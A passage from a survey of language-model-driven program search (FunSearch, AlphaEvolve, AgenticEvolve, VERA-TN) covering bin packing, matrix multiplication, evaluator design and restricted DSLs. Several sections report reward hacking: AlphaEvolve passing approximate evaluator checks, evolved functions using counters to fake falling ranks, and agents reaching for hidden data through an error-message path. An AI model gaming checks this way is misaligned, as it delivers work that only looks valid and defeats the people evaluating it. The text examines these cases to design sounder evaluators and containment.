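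The skeleton also leaves out information that the rules allow. The function receives the current item and the free space in the bins, but not the sizes of earlier items, which might help it predict what will arrive next. Romera-Paredes and colleagues cite older research in which heuristics with a memory of past items beat best fit. The designer's choice of inputs may have reduced performance without making the packings any safer.

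A valid packing also depends on the function returning an answer, and it may crash on an unusual item or enter an endless loop. During the search, Romera-Paredes and colleagues limited each bin-packing program to 300 seconds and 5 GB of memory. In a live system, if the fixed code can interrupt the function, it could use best fit for any item that the function fails to score in time. This would keep every packing valid, but it wouldn't correct bad scores that arrive on time.

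### How far the bin-packing gains carry over

Romera-Paredes and colleagues measured how far each rule's bin count exceeded a lower bound on the bins needed if all the items were known in advance. They evolved one function for item sizes spread evenly between 20 and 100, and another for sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, which resembles many real scheduling workloads.

| Item sizes | Items per list | Extra bins, best fit | Extra bins, evolved function |
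|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 120 | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| Even spread | 250 | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| Even spread | 500 | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| Even spread | 1,000 | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull | 5,000 | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull | 10,000 | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull | 100,000 | 3.79% | 0.03% |

The gains carried over well to longer lists. The training lists for the even spread had only 120 items, but the advantage over best fit was largest on lists of 1,000. Careful selection of functions partly explains this. When Romera-Paredes and colleagues repeated the Weibull search ten times, they excluded functions that used the number of bins, because they were training on 5,000 items and testing on 10,000.

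They did not test either function on the other distribution of sizes, and their explanation of the gains gives a reason to expect worse performance there. When no item is smaller than 20 units, a gap of 18 or 19 units can never be filled. Best fit sometimes leaves such gaps, and the evolved functions tend to avoid them. If smaller items might arrive, those gaps would be useful.

A calculation with the published function shows how much this can matter. Suppose 180 items arrive, all of size 10. Best fit puts 15 in each bin and uses 12 bins. A bin that holds 12 items has 30 units free, and adding another item would leave a gap of 20. The evolved function gives that choice a score of 0.98 and an empty bin 0.99, so it opens a new bin after every 12 items and uses 15 bins, 25% more than best fit.

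Even a change of units can remove the advantage. Measuring the earlier example in units one-tenth the size gives bins that hold 1,500 and items of 900, 450, 600 and 1,000. Putting the second item into bin 1 now leaves a gap of 150 instead of 15. That placement scores 0.99, the same as an empty bin, and the tie goes to bin 1. The function then uses three bins, as many as best fit.

Both examples lie outside the conditions for which the function evolved, so they are weak evidence of its average performance elsewhere. But they show that a small editable region can still produce a rule that depends heavily on its training data. A designer can fix the units problem by having the skeleton convert sizes before it calls the function. The designer can address changes in the mix of items by training on several distributions and comparing the function with the best-fit heuristic on recent data before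 using it.

There is a theoretical reason to expect a narrower search to generalise better, as long as new cases resemble the training data. Nguyen and colleagues compare searching over code with searching over more general design ideas, each of which has one standard program. Suppose that the loss on each case lies between 0 and 1, and that the search returns the idea whose program does best on n training cases. On average, its loss on new cases exceeds the best possible loss by at most

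δ + √(I / 2n)

Here δ is the largest possible drop in performance from replacing a program with the standard program for the same idea. I is the mutual information between the training cases and the chosen idea, which measures how strongly the choice depends on those cases. A search over code has no δ term, but its I may be larger.

The same reasoning applies to a skeleton if δ stands for the performance lost by excluding programs. The even-spread experiment used 20 training lists, so n = 20. If the search chooses from a million possible programs, I is at most ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, and the second term is at most 0.59. With a thousand programs, the second term is at most 0.42. These bounds are far too loose to predict differences of a few percent. They also assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, so they don't apply when item sizes change from between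 20 and 100 to a uniform 10.

### Programming contests

Concerns about new inputs matter less when the designer already has every input that will be scored. *Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming* (Veličković, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) applied FunSearch to Hash Code, a former Google contest in which teams of two to four people had four hours to find good solutions to very hard optimisation problems. Contestants received the inputs and submitted only their outputs, so a function had to work well on those inputs alone.

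For each problem, Veličković and colleagues wrote code to read the input, an evaluator, and a greedy algorithm that served as the skeleton, which they called the backbone. FunSearch evolved the function that scored the algorithm's possible next steps, and rated each version of that function by the contest points the algorithm earned with it. They treated each input as a separate problem and sometimes wrote different backbones for inputs to the same contest.

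A greedy algorithm often has to make several kinds of choice. In the 2022 contest, for example, it had to choose a project and then fill the roles within it. FunSearch could evolve only one function, so Veličković and colleagues gave that function an extra input indicating which kind of choice to score. This worked, but it is an awkward workaround for a limit that whole-program systems such as AlphaEvolve do not have.

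They tested the method on all eight online qualification rounds from 2015 to 2022. With a simple hand-written scoring function, none of the backbones reached the top 1% of teams or qualified for the final. With the evolved functions, all eight did both, and five beat the top-ranked team. The researchers sometimes improved a backbone after studying FunSearch's output, but they included those improvements in the baseline, so the comparison fairly measures what the evolved function added.

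They also limited the search to two hours, which would leave a team two hours to write the backbone and the other code. During the search, FunSearch evaluated about 10,500 programs on average, and the results would have qualified for the final in six of the eight years. This is weaker evidence than a live contest entry, because the researchers did not have to write their backbones under the same time pressure.

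Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model used, may also have seen Hash Code solutions during training. Veličković and colleagues reply that their backbones were not in its training data, so it could not simply copy an old scoring function that fit them. The prompts described the contest tasks only through the backbone code and earlier scoring functions, and most of the final functions needed at least 10 to 30 successive improvements. This makes direct copying unlikely, though the model could still have learned useful general ideas from past solutions. Veličković and colleagues also report good results on a problem from a more recent contest, chosen to reduce the risk that the model had seen its solutions.

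### Ranking functions in algebraic geometry

The algebraic geometry project described earlier needs a function that works far beyond its test cases. The project concerns singularities, points where a shape defined by equations crosses itself or has a sharp tip. Mathematicians try to remove singularities with repeated "blow-ups", which replace part of the shape with a more detailed version. To prove that the process ends, they look for a ranking function, which assigns each stage a value that keeps falling but cannot fall forever.

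Such functions exist for equations over ordinary numbers. Nobody has found a general one for positive characteristic, where arithmetic wraps around at a prime p, as a clock does at 12. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, Gergely Bérczi searched for one in a simplified setting with p = 3 and four dimensions.

In Bérczi's design, fixed code chose each blow-up, simulated it, and described the resulting singularity with numbers drawn from a list of 26 measurements. The evolved function turned these numbers into a rank. Because known measures can stay level or rise temporarily in positive characteristic, Bérczi required the rank to fall within a limited number of steps rather than at every step, and the evaluator counted violations.

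In the first few runs, some functions relied on signals that changed with time, such as the number of extra surfaces the blow-ups had created so far. By counting these surfaces, a function can make its rank fall steadily whether or not the singularity is getting simpler. Bérczi restricted the inputs to a fixed list of features of the current state and added a test that identical inputs always give identical outputs. The test would not have been enough by itself, because a function that uses a counter passes it if the counter is one of the inputs, so the designer also has to choose the inputs carefully.

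Bérczi ran about eleven experiments and changed the measurements and test cases along the way. The first successful function had no violations on 71 singularities, but its values were continuous, and such values can keep falling without reaching zero, as in 1, ½, ¼ and so on. A second function used discrete values to avoid this problem and also had no violations. He then found counterexamples to a conjecture about that function, extended the test set to 100 difficult cases that included them, and evolved a third function with no violations on the extended set.

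The skeleton prevented the evolved function from choosing easier blow-ups, but it could not guarantee that the rank would fall for singularities outside the test set. In bin packing, the fixed code enforces the central rule by listing only bins with room. Here, the evolved function itself has to satisfy the central rule that the rank must fall. Its 100 successful tests do not prove that it always will, so Bérczi presents the outcome as two conjectures.

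## The case for evolving whole programs and judging them by score

A fixed skeleton works well when its designer knows which part of the program needs improving, but often nobody knows. The alternative is to let the model rewrite almost everything except the evaluator, and to keep whatever scores best. AlphaEvolve is the best-known system of this kind.

The case for evolving whole programs has grown stronger as language models have improved. A model that rarely makes mistakes in routine code has less need for a skeleton that supplies it, and the designer no longer has to guess which part of the program can be improved.

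### From one function to whole files

Novikov and colleagues compare AlphaEvolve with FunSearch as follows:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the model evolves | One function | A whole code file |
| Length of evolved code | 10 to 20 lines | Up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | Any |
| Time to evaluate a program | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors or accelerator chips |
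| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Choice of model | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | The strongest available, which improve results |
| Prompt | Earlier programs only | Detailed context and feedback |
| Scores | One | Several at once |

These are typical behaviours of the two systems, not experimental results. AlphaEvolve's better results could come from the larger editable region, the stronger models or the richer prompts, since all three changed at once.

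Some of the changes also depend on each other. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, so its users can spend about 100 hours of computing time evaluating a single program. This makes it practical to evolve a program that itself runs a long search.

AlphaEvolve's users can still choose a narrow editable region. Novikov and colleagues hypothesize that a short function that builds the answer directly may work best when the answer is highly symmetric, as in FunSearch's cap set problem. For less regular answers, they prefer to evolve a search program.

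### Multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications

The schoolbook method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen published a method for 2 × 2 matrices that takes seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4 × 4 matrix as four 2 × 2 blocks and applying his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve's algorithm takes 48 and works for matrices of complex numbers.

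Saving one multiplication matters because the same algorithm works when the entries are blocks of a larger matrix. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices involves five levels of blocks, so it takes 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, about 10% fewer. Novikov and colleagues note that earlier algorithms used fewer than 49 multiplications, but those do not work on blocks.

Algorithms of this kind are made of products such as a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂), which is one of Strassen's seven. Each product multiplies a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the second. The algorithm then adds the product, with further weights, to entries of the answer. Let uᵣ, vᵣ and wᵣ be the three lists of 16 weights for product number r. The algorithm is correct if

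u₁(i)v₁(j)w₁(k) + … + u₄₈(i)v₄₈(j)w₄₈(k) = T(i, j, k)

for all i, j and k from 1 to 16. Here T(i, j, k) is 1 if entry i of the first matrix times entry j of the second belongs in entry k of the answer, and 0 otherwise. These are the 4,096 table entries mentioned earlier.

Novikov and colleagues gave the language model a standard numerical optimiser, which starts from random values for the 2,304 weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error in this equation. AlphaEvolve evolved the optimiser, so the language model did not write the weights itself. The evaluator ran each version of the optimiser from several random starts on a set of matrix sizes. It scored the version by the smallest number of products it reached for each size and by the share of starts that reached that number.

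An optimiser usually stops near an exact solution, and a nearly correct algorithm gives wrong answers. The evaluator therefore rounded every weight to the nearest whole or half number, which allowed an exact comparison with the table. The prompt also asked for weights close to whole numbers, so the model added a penalty for weights far from a whole or half number.

The model made this change and many others over 15 successive edits. It also changed the optimiser's update rule, its starting weights and the range of settings it tried, and added random noise at several points. A search limited to one of these components could not have combined these changes. However, the original optimiser already used complex numbers, so people had made that important choice.

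The evolved optimisers beat the best known result for 14 matrix sizes. For multiplying a 3 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 7 matrix, for example, the number of multiplications fell from 66 to 63. For 3 × 3 matrices, AlphaEvolve only matched the best known count of 23.

Others soon improved on the 48-multiplication algorithm. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, removed the need for complex numbers. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two matrices leaves their product unchanged, so they could turn one correct algorithm into another with the same number of multiplications. They found a version whose weights are all rational, which works in any number system except those where 1 + 1 = 0. They also mention that someone had announced a similar result before AlphaEvolve's. *A more accurate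 rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gives a rational version with better numerical accuracy.

More specialised methods have also matched AlphaEvolve on other matrix sizes. In a "flip graph", every point is a correct multiplication algorithm and every step is a small change that produces another correct one. *Fast Matrix Multiplication via Ternary Meta Flip Graphs* (2025) reports that such a search matched AlphaEvolve's 96 multiplications for a 4 × 4 matrix times a 4 × 8 matrix, using only the weights −1, 0 and 1. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (2026) reports improvements for 79 sizes, including 115 multiplications for 4 × 4 times 4 × 10.

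A flip graph is a very restricted search space that contains only correct algorithms. Searching it still gives good results on matrix multiplication, so the freedom to write arbitrary programs is not essential for this problem. But mathematicians had to devise flip graphs specifically for matrix multiplication, whereas AlphaEvolve started from an ordinary optimiser and also works on scheduling and circle packing.

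### How much did whole-file evolution contribute?

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve's components by removing them one at a time (an ablation) on two problems, matrix multiplication and kissing numbers. A kissing number is the largest number of non-overlapping spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size.

The AlphaEvolve paper tests the effect of whole-file evolution only on matrix multiplication. In the restricted version, the model could change only the optimiser's loss function, which measures error. The researchers ran each version three times and averaged its performance over all the matrix sizes. They conclude that every component they removed, including whole-file evolution, had contributed significantly.

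The results appear as curves of performance against computing budget, without final values. The vertical axis shows an aggregate score, so a reader cannot convert the gap between two curves into a number of multiplications. The graph also does not show whether the restricted search could have reached 48 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices with more time.

The loss function is also only one possible editable region. Letting the model change the starting weights or the update rule instead might have worked better or worse. The experiment is good evidence that restricting edits to the loss function hurt on this problem, but three runs on one problem are weak evidence about narrow editable regions in general.

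### The study of 67 mathematical problems

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, 2025) provides much broader evidence of what free programs can do. It reports the results, including failures, of applying AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of the problems and improved on them in several.

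Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. This is a strong practical argument for a general system, because a designer who uses narrow editable regions may have to write a new skeleton for each problem.

One of the two ways Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve was "search mode", as in the original AlphaEvolve paper. Each program has a limited time to improve one object, such as a packing of 11 shapes. Calling a language model is slow, but one call can produce a program that tries millions of objects. Early in a run, the most successful programs often make large, rough improvements, and later ones make fine adjustments. The final object may therefore come from a chain of programs that is hard to interpret, but people can still check and study the object.

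In "generalizer mode", the program has to build a good object for every size. The evaluator runs it on many sizes and averages the results. This is harder, but it can reveal a pattern that mathematicians can turn into a theorem.

Kakeya sets are the best example. Take the points with three coordinates from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime and arithmetic wraps around at p. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. When p leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 4, AlphaEvolve's construction gives a Kakeya set with at most

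p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. The best previous construction had the same first two terms, so the improvement is small and affects only the remainder.

Tests on many primes could not prove the bound for all primes, so Georgiev and colleagues gave the construction to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which derived the formula and a proof. They compared the formula with the actual sizes of the sets for several primes. Another Google system, AlphaProof, then translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

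This process worked only for fairly simple proofs. In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction whose proof involved more advanced mathematics and gave no exact formula to compare with the measured sizes. AlphaProof could not handle this proof, so the researchers checked it by hand, as they did in five dimensions.

People also contributed to the discoveries themselves. For Nikodym sets, which are closely related to Kakeya sets, AlphaEvolve proposed a complicated three-dimensional construction. The researchers simplified it and then found a better construction, which became the basis of a separate paper by Tao. In a two-dimensional version of the problem, AlphaEvolve fell well short of the known result until the researchers told it what size was possible. It then matched that result to within a small error term. Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve always did much better when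 an expert on the problem used it.

*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) also highlights an optimal arrangement of tiles for a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Georgiev and colleagues think experts could have matched some of the improvements with conventional methods. They think AlphaEvolve works best when the answer combines standard ideas that nobody has had time to try together, and they do not recommend it for problems that need a deep new insight.

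Georgiev and colleagues found that programs generalised better when they showed AlphaEvolve earlier solutions only for small sizes, perhaps because this steered the search towards simple patterns. This restricted the information available to the search and left the program free, but the effect resembles the gain from symmetry in FunSearch.

### Loopholes in the evaluators

AlphaEvolve sometimes raised its score without solving the intended problem. Georgiev and colleagues call this a "cheating phenomenon" and trace several cases to evaluators that replaced an exact condition with an approximate one.

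One such condition is that a function must be positive everywhere. A computer cannot check infinitely many points one by one, so an evaluator might check only a grid. If the grid contains only multiples of 1/N, the evaluator would accept cos(2πNx), which equals 1 at every grid point but falls to −1 halfway between them. A search that runs millions of candidates is likely to find such functions if they score higher.

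One solution is to accept only functions defined by a finite list of numbers, such as step functions. A step function is positive everywhere if each of its steps is positive. Another solution is to limit how steep the function can be. If its steepness never exceeds L and the grid points are a distance h apart, the function can drop by at most Lh/2 between a grid point and the nearest midpoint, so it is positive everywhere if every grid value is greater than Lh/2.

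Other loopholes came from using cheap language models that gave unreliable answers in the problem set-up. Searches also drifted towards trivial solutions that satisfied the stated rules but had no mathematical interest, so Georgiev and colleagues had to design evaluators that ruled them out.

A smoother score can help the search but can also be less exact. When the goal was to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches, Georgiev and colleagues found that a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than counting the pairs that touched. As with any graded score, the final arrangement still needs an exact check.

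### Arguments for still more freedom

In *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms*, Lou, Luo and Meng (2026) argue that searches should be even less restricted. They write that editing one short function is "too narrow" to improve a whole algorithm for analysing maps. Such an edit could not replace the way the algorithm starts, reorganise its objective, or add a penalty for each region.

Their own search evolved an algorithm that divides a map into connected regions, each with its own statistical pattern. The search used only simulated maps whose correct division was known. They tested the finished algorithm on 150 simulated maps and 11 real data sets. It did better than the algorithm they started from, versions evolved without geographic knowledge, and four established methods.

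This shows that their overall approach worked, but it does not test their complaint about function-level edits, because Lou and colleagues compared ways of giving the model geographic knowledge, not sizes of editable region. By definition, a search cannot change code outside its editable region, but their experiments do not show whether changing that code produced the gains.

*ResearchEVO* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticises fixed templates for limiting a search to small refinements. It describes a program as a pair W = (F, S), where F is the set of functions and S is how they fit together. In each round, the model proposes one candidate that changes a function and another that reorganises the program. The reasoning is that improving a greedy algorithm's scoring function eventually stops helping, because the greedy method itself becomes the limit. A new structure can remove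 that limit, but its new functions then need improving.

The first test was on quantum error correction, in which a decoder uses measurements to work out which errors have occurred in a quantum computer. On data from Google's quantum hardware, the evolved decoder made 0.9% fewer errors on average than the standard one, with gains from 0.4% to 1.3%. The search changed only the function that sets the weights for an existing matching algorithm. A system like FunSearch could have evolved the same function, so the result doesn't show a benefit from changing the algorithm's structure.

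The second test is more relevant. Zhao and colleagues set out to improve the function that balances different errors when training neural networks to solve physics equations. Their search also changed the network's structure by adding shortcut connections. The resulting algorithm was more accurate than two standard training methods on three test problems, and removing the shortcuts made it less accurate. But Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the finished algorithm, not parts of the search, so a search that did not treat structure separately might have found the shortcuts too.

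*AgenticEvolve* offers much better evidence, though for a different kind of freedom, an agent's freedom to run its own experiments. The paper compares its system with an otherwise identical one that cannot run experiments, and with OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve.

One task was the online bin packing problem from FunSearch. For the 20 benchmark lists, the table shows the average number of bins used beyond a lower bound. On the same lists, best fit used 5.8% more bins than the lower bound, and FunSearch's function used 5.3% more. Each average covers five runs, with the estimated model cost per run in parentheses.

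| Model | With experiments | Without experiments | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.9% ($1.08) | 5.1% ($0.42) | 5.1% ($3.06) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.1% ($4.48) | 5.6% ($0.56) | 5.0% ($0.69) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 3.1% ($3.69) | 5.3% ($0.34) | 5.5% ($1.10) |

In one run, the agent generated 400 lists of items and measured where best fit wasted space. Bins with less than 20 units left accounted for 58% of the waste, because no item was that small. The agent then estimated U(L), the expected waste for a bin with L units free. Its new rule placed an item of size s in the bin where doing so reduced expected waste the most, that is, where U(L) − U(L − s) was largest. The agent's first submitted program cut the extra bins on the hidden evaluation lists from 6.6% to 5.4%.

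The system with experiments also did best on average with all three models in a second task, scheduling jobs in a simulated workshop. Across both tasks, nine of the twelve comparisons with the other two systems were statistically significant. On twelve problems that required recovering an equation from data, the system with experiments found the correct structure in eleven, and the version without experiments found it in six. Each method had only one run per problem in that test.

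The experiments clearly helped, but on bin packing they made a run about three to eleven times as expensive. The researchers did not test whether the version without experiments could catch up if it spent the same total on more evaluations. All three models were small and fast, so stronger models might benefit less.

This freedom applies to how the model works, not to what the final program may do. In the bin-packing task, as in FunSearch, fixed code still selected the bins with room and the evolved program only scored them. The gains therefore came without making the skeleton less restrictive.

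### Why exact checks allow free programs, and when they do not

Defenders of evolving whole programs argue that nobody needs to guarantee how the generated code will behave when an evaluator can check the discovery exactly, as with a circle packing or the 48-multiplication algorithm. They are responding to the obvious objection that nobody can give such a guarantee for hundreds of lines of generated code.

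This reply is correct, and it applies to much of AlphaEvolve's record in mathematics. In the original paper, Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known object in about 75% of cases and found a better one in about 20%.

The reply depends on an exact evaluator, and the loopholes above show how easily an approximation can break it. The program must also be unable to influence the check or read data that the evaluator is supposed to hide. In an early equation-finding run of *AgenticEvolve*, in the version without experiments, a candidate found the training data through a file path in an error message. The researchers then restricted the error messages and repeated the affected runs. Agents still tried to reach hidden data in the final runs. An audit found no successful attempt, but the system had no operating-system sandbox to stop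 them.

The reply doesn't apply when the discovered program must work on new inputs. The general Kakeya construction needed a proof for this reason, but a scheduling rule usually has none.

Google's engineers dealt with this in two ways. When AlphaEvolve rewrote part of an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips, they required the new circuit to pass separate verification, and the chip's designers confirmed that it was correct. For a matrix multiplication routine used to train the Gemini models, they let AlphaEvolve change only the rule for dividing each calculation into smaller blocks. The mathematical operation stayed fixed, so a bad rule could only have made the routine slower. The rule AlphaEvolve found made the routine 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

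## The case for a restricted language with hard rules kept in trusted code

Google's engineers protected the Gemini matrix routine by preventing AlphaEvolve from changing its mathematical operation. A designer can apply the same idea to a whole search. The model writes in a small language that contains only what a decision rule needs. Trusted code, which people control and the search cannot change, enforces every hard rule. The search will miss some good programs, but the designer knows in advance what no candidate program can do.

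*From Intents to Algorithms* (Ojaghi, Vilalta and Muñoz, 2026) applies this approach to transport networks, which carry data between an operator's sites. The design is called VERA-TN.

### How VERA-TN divides the work

A network operator receives requests to carry traffic. Each request has two endpoints, a bandwidth, a maximum delay and a priority. When the network can't carry all of them, the operator has to decide which requests to accept and which path each should take.

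In VERA-TN, a candidate program consists of two functions, one that scores requests and one that scores the possible paths for a request. The model must write both in a typed DSL, where every expression has a declared kind of value, so that a checker can reject an operation on the wrong kind. The DSL offers weighted sums, minimum, maximum, products with a bounded result, thresholds, if-then-else, and comparisons that use a second criterion only to break ties. It has no recursion, unlimited loops, imports, or access to files or the network.

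The functions read a fixed list of numbers that trusted code has worked out, such as how full the busiest link on a path would become. They return scores and do nothing else. Only a trusted program, the allocator, can change the state of the network:

1. It finds a few loop-free paths for each request and removes those that exceed the maximum delay.
2. It takes the requests in order, from the highest score to the lowest.
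3. For each request, it tries the paths from the lowest score to the highest and accepts the first on which every link has room. A link has room if its present load plus the new bandwidth is at most its capacity.
4. It adds the bandwidth to the load on those links, or rejects the request if no path has room.

Suppose three requests need the same link, which has a capacity of 10 units. Request A needs 6 units and has priority 1. Requests B and C need 5 units each and have priority 3 each. If the candidate puts A first, the allocator accepts A and has to reject the others, for a total priority of 1. If it puts B and C first, the allocator accepts both, for a total of 6. A bad candidate can therefore lose most of the achievable priority, but it cannot put more than 10 units on the link.

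### The feasibility theorem

Ojaghi and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Whatever the two functions contain, every accepted request gets exactly one valid path within its delay limit, and no link exceeds its capacity. The proof rests on four assumptions:

- No link is overloaded at the start.
- Every path that the trusted code offers is free of loops, joins the right endpoints and meets the delay limit.
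- The allocator accepts a path only after checking that every link on it has room.
- The allocator updates the loads in one indivisible step.

The capacity rule holds by induction over the accepted requests. No link is overloaded before the first acceptance, and the check ensures that no acceptance overloads a link. The other rules hold because the candidate only ranks paths that are already valid, and the allocator gives each request at most one of them.

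The last assumption is easy to break in a live system. Suppose a link with a capacity of 10 carries 4 units, and two requests for 5 units arrive together. If two copies of the allocator check them before either records its decision, both find that 4 + 5 is at most 10 and accept their requests, so the load rises to 14. The theorem also covers only the network that the allocator's figures describe. If damage cuts a link's capacity below its current load, the first assumption no longer holds.

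The proof doesn't depend on the DSL, so it would work equally well for scoring functions in Python, as in FunSearch's bin packing. But a Python function might never return, or might tamper with the code around it, and the DSL has no operations for either. The design also checks each candidate twice before it reaches the network. A static check rejects programs that use unlisted operations or inputs, contain constants outside a set range, or exceed a size limit. A runtime check runs the program on small, awkward cases and rejects it if it crashes, takes too long, or returns scores that are infinite or change between runs.

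### A test with ten numbers instead of programs

The released study used neither a language model nor the DSL. Each candidate was a list of ten numbers that controlled the order of requests and the weight of path features such as load and delay. An evolutionary search ran for 14 generations with 24 lists in each.

Ojaghi and colleagues tested the result on 150 cases that the search had not used. The cases covered five levels of traffic, with 30 random variations of each, on a network of 28 nodes and 54 links. The score is the total priority of the accepted requests divided by the highest total an exact solver could reach.

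| Method | Mean priority-utility ratio | Cases with the highest possible priority |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, in order of arrival | 0.805 | 5.3% |
| Greedy rule, highest priority first | 0.940 | 20.0% |
| Random search with the same budget | 0.952 | 26.7% |
| Evolution | 0.958 | 33.3% |

Random search achieved about two-thirds of evolution's gain over the greedy rule. The remaining gain was small but statistically significant. On networks built from official data, the evolved lists barely beat the greedy rule, scoring 0.9794 against 0.9785 on a national network and 0.6134 against 0.6126 on regional ones.

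An operator with a network as small as the test network would not need a heuristic, since the exact solver took a median of 26 milliseconds. Heuristics become useful on larger networks. In every case tried with 168 nodes or more, the solver failed to prove a solution optimal within two seconds.

The study supports the claim that trusted code can limit the harm a bad rule does. On the official data, all 1,536 test runs stayed within the capacity and delay limits, as the theorem predicts. This is useful evidence that the allocator's code matches the proof, but it is a weak test of containment, because a rule that is only a list of ten numbers cannot loop forever or open a file. The static check for model-written programs has not yet been tried on one.

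The study provides no evidence on whether language models can discover good routing rules. Ojaghi and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a comparison between language models and ordinary genetic programming in the same DSL.

### A grammar small enough to analyse by hand

A much smaller language shows what a designer gains and loses. Its grammar, the set of rules for forming programs, has two lines:

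E → feature | constant | E + E | min(E, E)

P → E | if E ≤ E then E else E

The arrow means "can be" and the vertical bar means "or". An expression E is a feature, a constant, the sum of two expressions, or the smaller of two expressions. A program P is either one expression or one if-then-else made of four expressions.

Let there be four features, all between 0 and 1: the priority and bandwidth of a request, and the delay and load of a path. Let the constants be 0, 0.5 and 1. The following program scores paths, with the lowest score preferred:

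if 0.5 ≤ priority then delay else load

It sends important requests along the fastest path and other requests along the least loaded one. It has four leaves, which are places where a feature or a constant appears.

Every program in this language halts, and a program with n leaves returns a number between 0 and n. The proof is by induction on the size of the expression:

- **A feature or constant** takes one step to read and lies between 0 and 1.
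- **A sum** has two smaller parts, with a and b leaves. By assumption, both parts halt, with values between 0 and a and between 0 and b. Adding them takes one more step and gives a value between 0 and a + b.
- **A minimum** halts for the same reason, and its value is no larger than either part.
- **An if-then-else** compares two expressions that halt and returns one of two others that halt. That expression has fewer than n leaves, so its value lies between 0 and n.

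Rice's theorem is no obstacle here, because the language has no loops.

The programs are also easy to count. With seven possible leaves and two operations, there are 2 × 7 × 7 = 98 expressions with two leaves. An expression with three leaves joins a single leaf to one of these 98, in either order, which gives 2 × (7 × 98 + 98 × 7) = 2,744. Continuing this way gives the following totals, which count a + b and b + a separately.

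| Leaves | Without if-then-else | With if-then-else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 98 | 0 | 98 |
| 3 | 2,744 | 0 | 2,744 |
| 4 | 96,040 | 2,401 | 98,441 |
| 5 | 3,764,768 | 134,456 | 3,899,224 |
| 6 | 158,120,256 | 6,588,344 | 164,708,600 |

If each evaluation takes a millisecond, a computer can try every program with up to four leaves in under two minutes, so the search doesn't need a language model. Trying every program with up to six leaves takes about two days. After that, each extra leaf multiplies the work by roughly 40, and a model that proposes sensible programs could avoid much of that work.

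Programs in such a language can be very short. For example, the word "load" stands for trusted code that goes through every link on a path, adds the new bandwidth, divides by the capacity and keeps the largest result. In plain Python, the model would have to write that loop itself. With a vocabulary like this, the very long programs that Blum's theorem describes may rarely arise.

### A useful rule that the grammar cannot state

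A sensible way to order requests is by priority per unit of bandwidth. Suppose a link has a capacity of 10 units. One request needs all 10 and has priority 5, while two smaller requests each need 5 and have priority 3. Ordering by priority alone serves the large request, for a total priority of 5. Ordering by ratio serves the two small requests first, because their ratio is 0.6 and the large request's is 0.5, for a total priority of 6.

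No program in the small grammar can reproduce this order for all requests. If we plot requests with bandwidth on the horizontal axis and priority on the vertical axis, keeping the other features fixed, requests with the same ratio lie on a straight line through the origin, and each ratio has a different line. Sums, minimums and a single if-then-else can only divide the plot into a finite number of regions, each scored by a weighted sum. Within a region, the lines of equal score are parallel, unless every request has the same score. The lines of equal ratio all meet at the origin, so they are not parallel, and the program will put some requests in the wrong order.

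The language has no division, and neither does VERA-TN's list of operations. The designer can add it, but then has to handle division by zero, a weakness of the evolved Borg function. One solution is to replace any denominator below 0.01 with 0.01. Division then makes a number at most 100 times larger, so the induction needs one more case and the bound on the output rises, but every program still halts.

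Some tasks also need loops, which Linux permits within limits in eBPF, a restricted instruction set for small programs that users load into the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel loads a program only if a verifier, which analyses the possible paths through it, can establish that the program ends and accesses only permitted memory. This suits a search for kernel policies, such as rules for sharing a processor, because the model can use the verifier's error messages to revise a rejected candidate. But the verifier also rejects some harmless programs, and a policy that passes may still share the processor badly.

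### Enforcing a language while the model writes

Constrained decoding avoids the model calls that a filter wastes on forbidden programs. Before the model picks each token, the software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the rest. For example, the small grammar allows a feature, a constant or another "min" after "min(", but not a comma.

The software therefore has to determine whether an unfinished text can still become a valid program, whereas ordinary compilers check only finished programs. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker that does this for a large part of TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with declared types. The checker covers types as well as grammar because 94% of the compile errors in the paper's tests were type errors, such as passing a number to a function that requires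 text.

The checker reads the program one character at a time and keeps a set of possible states. Each state records which part of the program is in progress, which variables exist and what type of value must come next. The design ensures that every state the checker can reach has some continuation to a complete, well-typed program (the prefix property). Text that leaves at least one state is therefore the beginning of a valid program, and the software blocks any token that would leave none.

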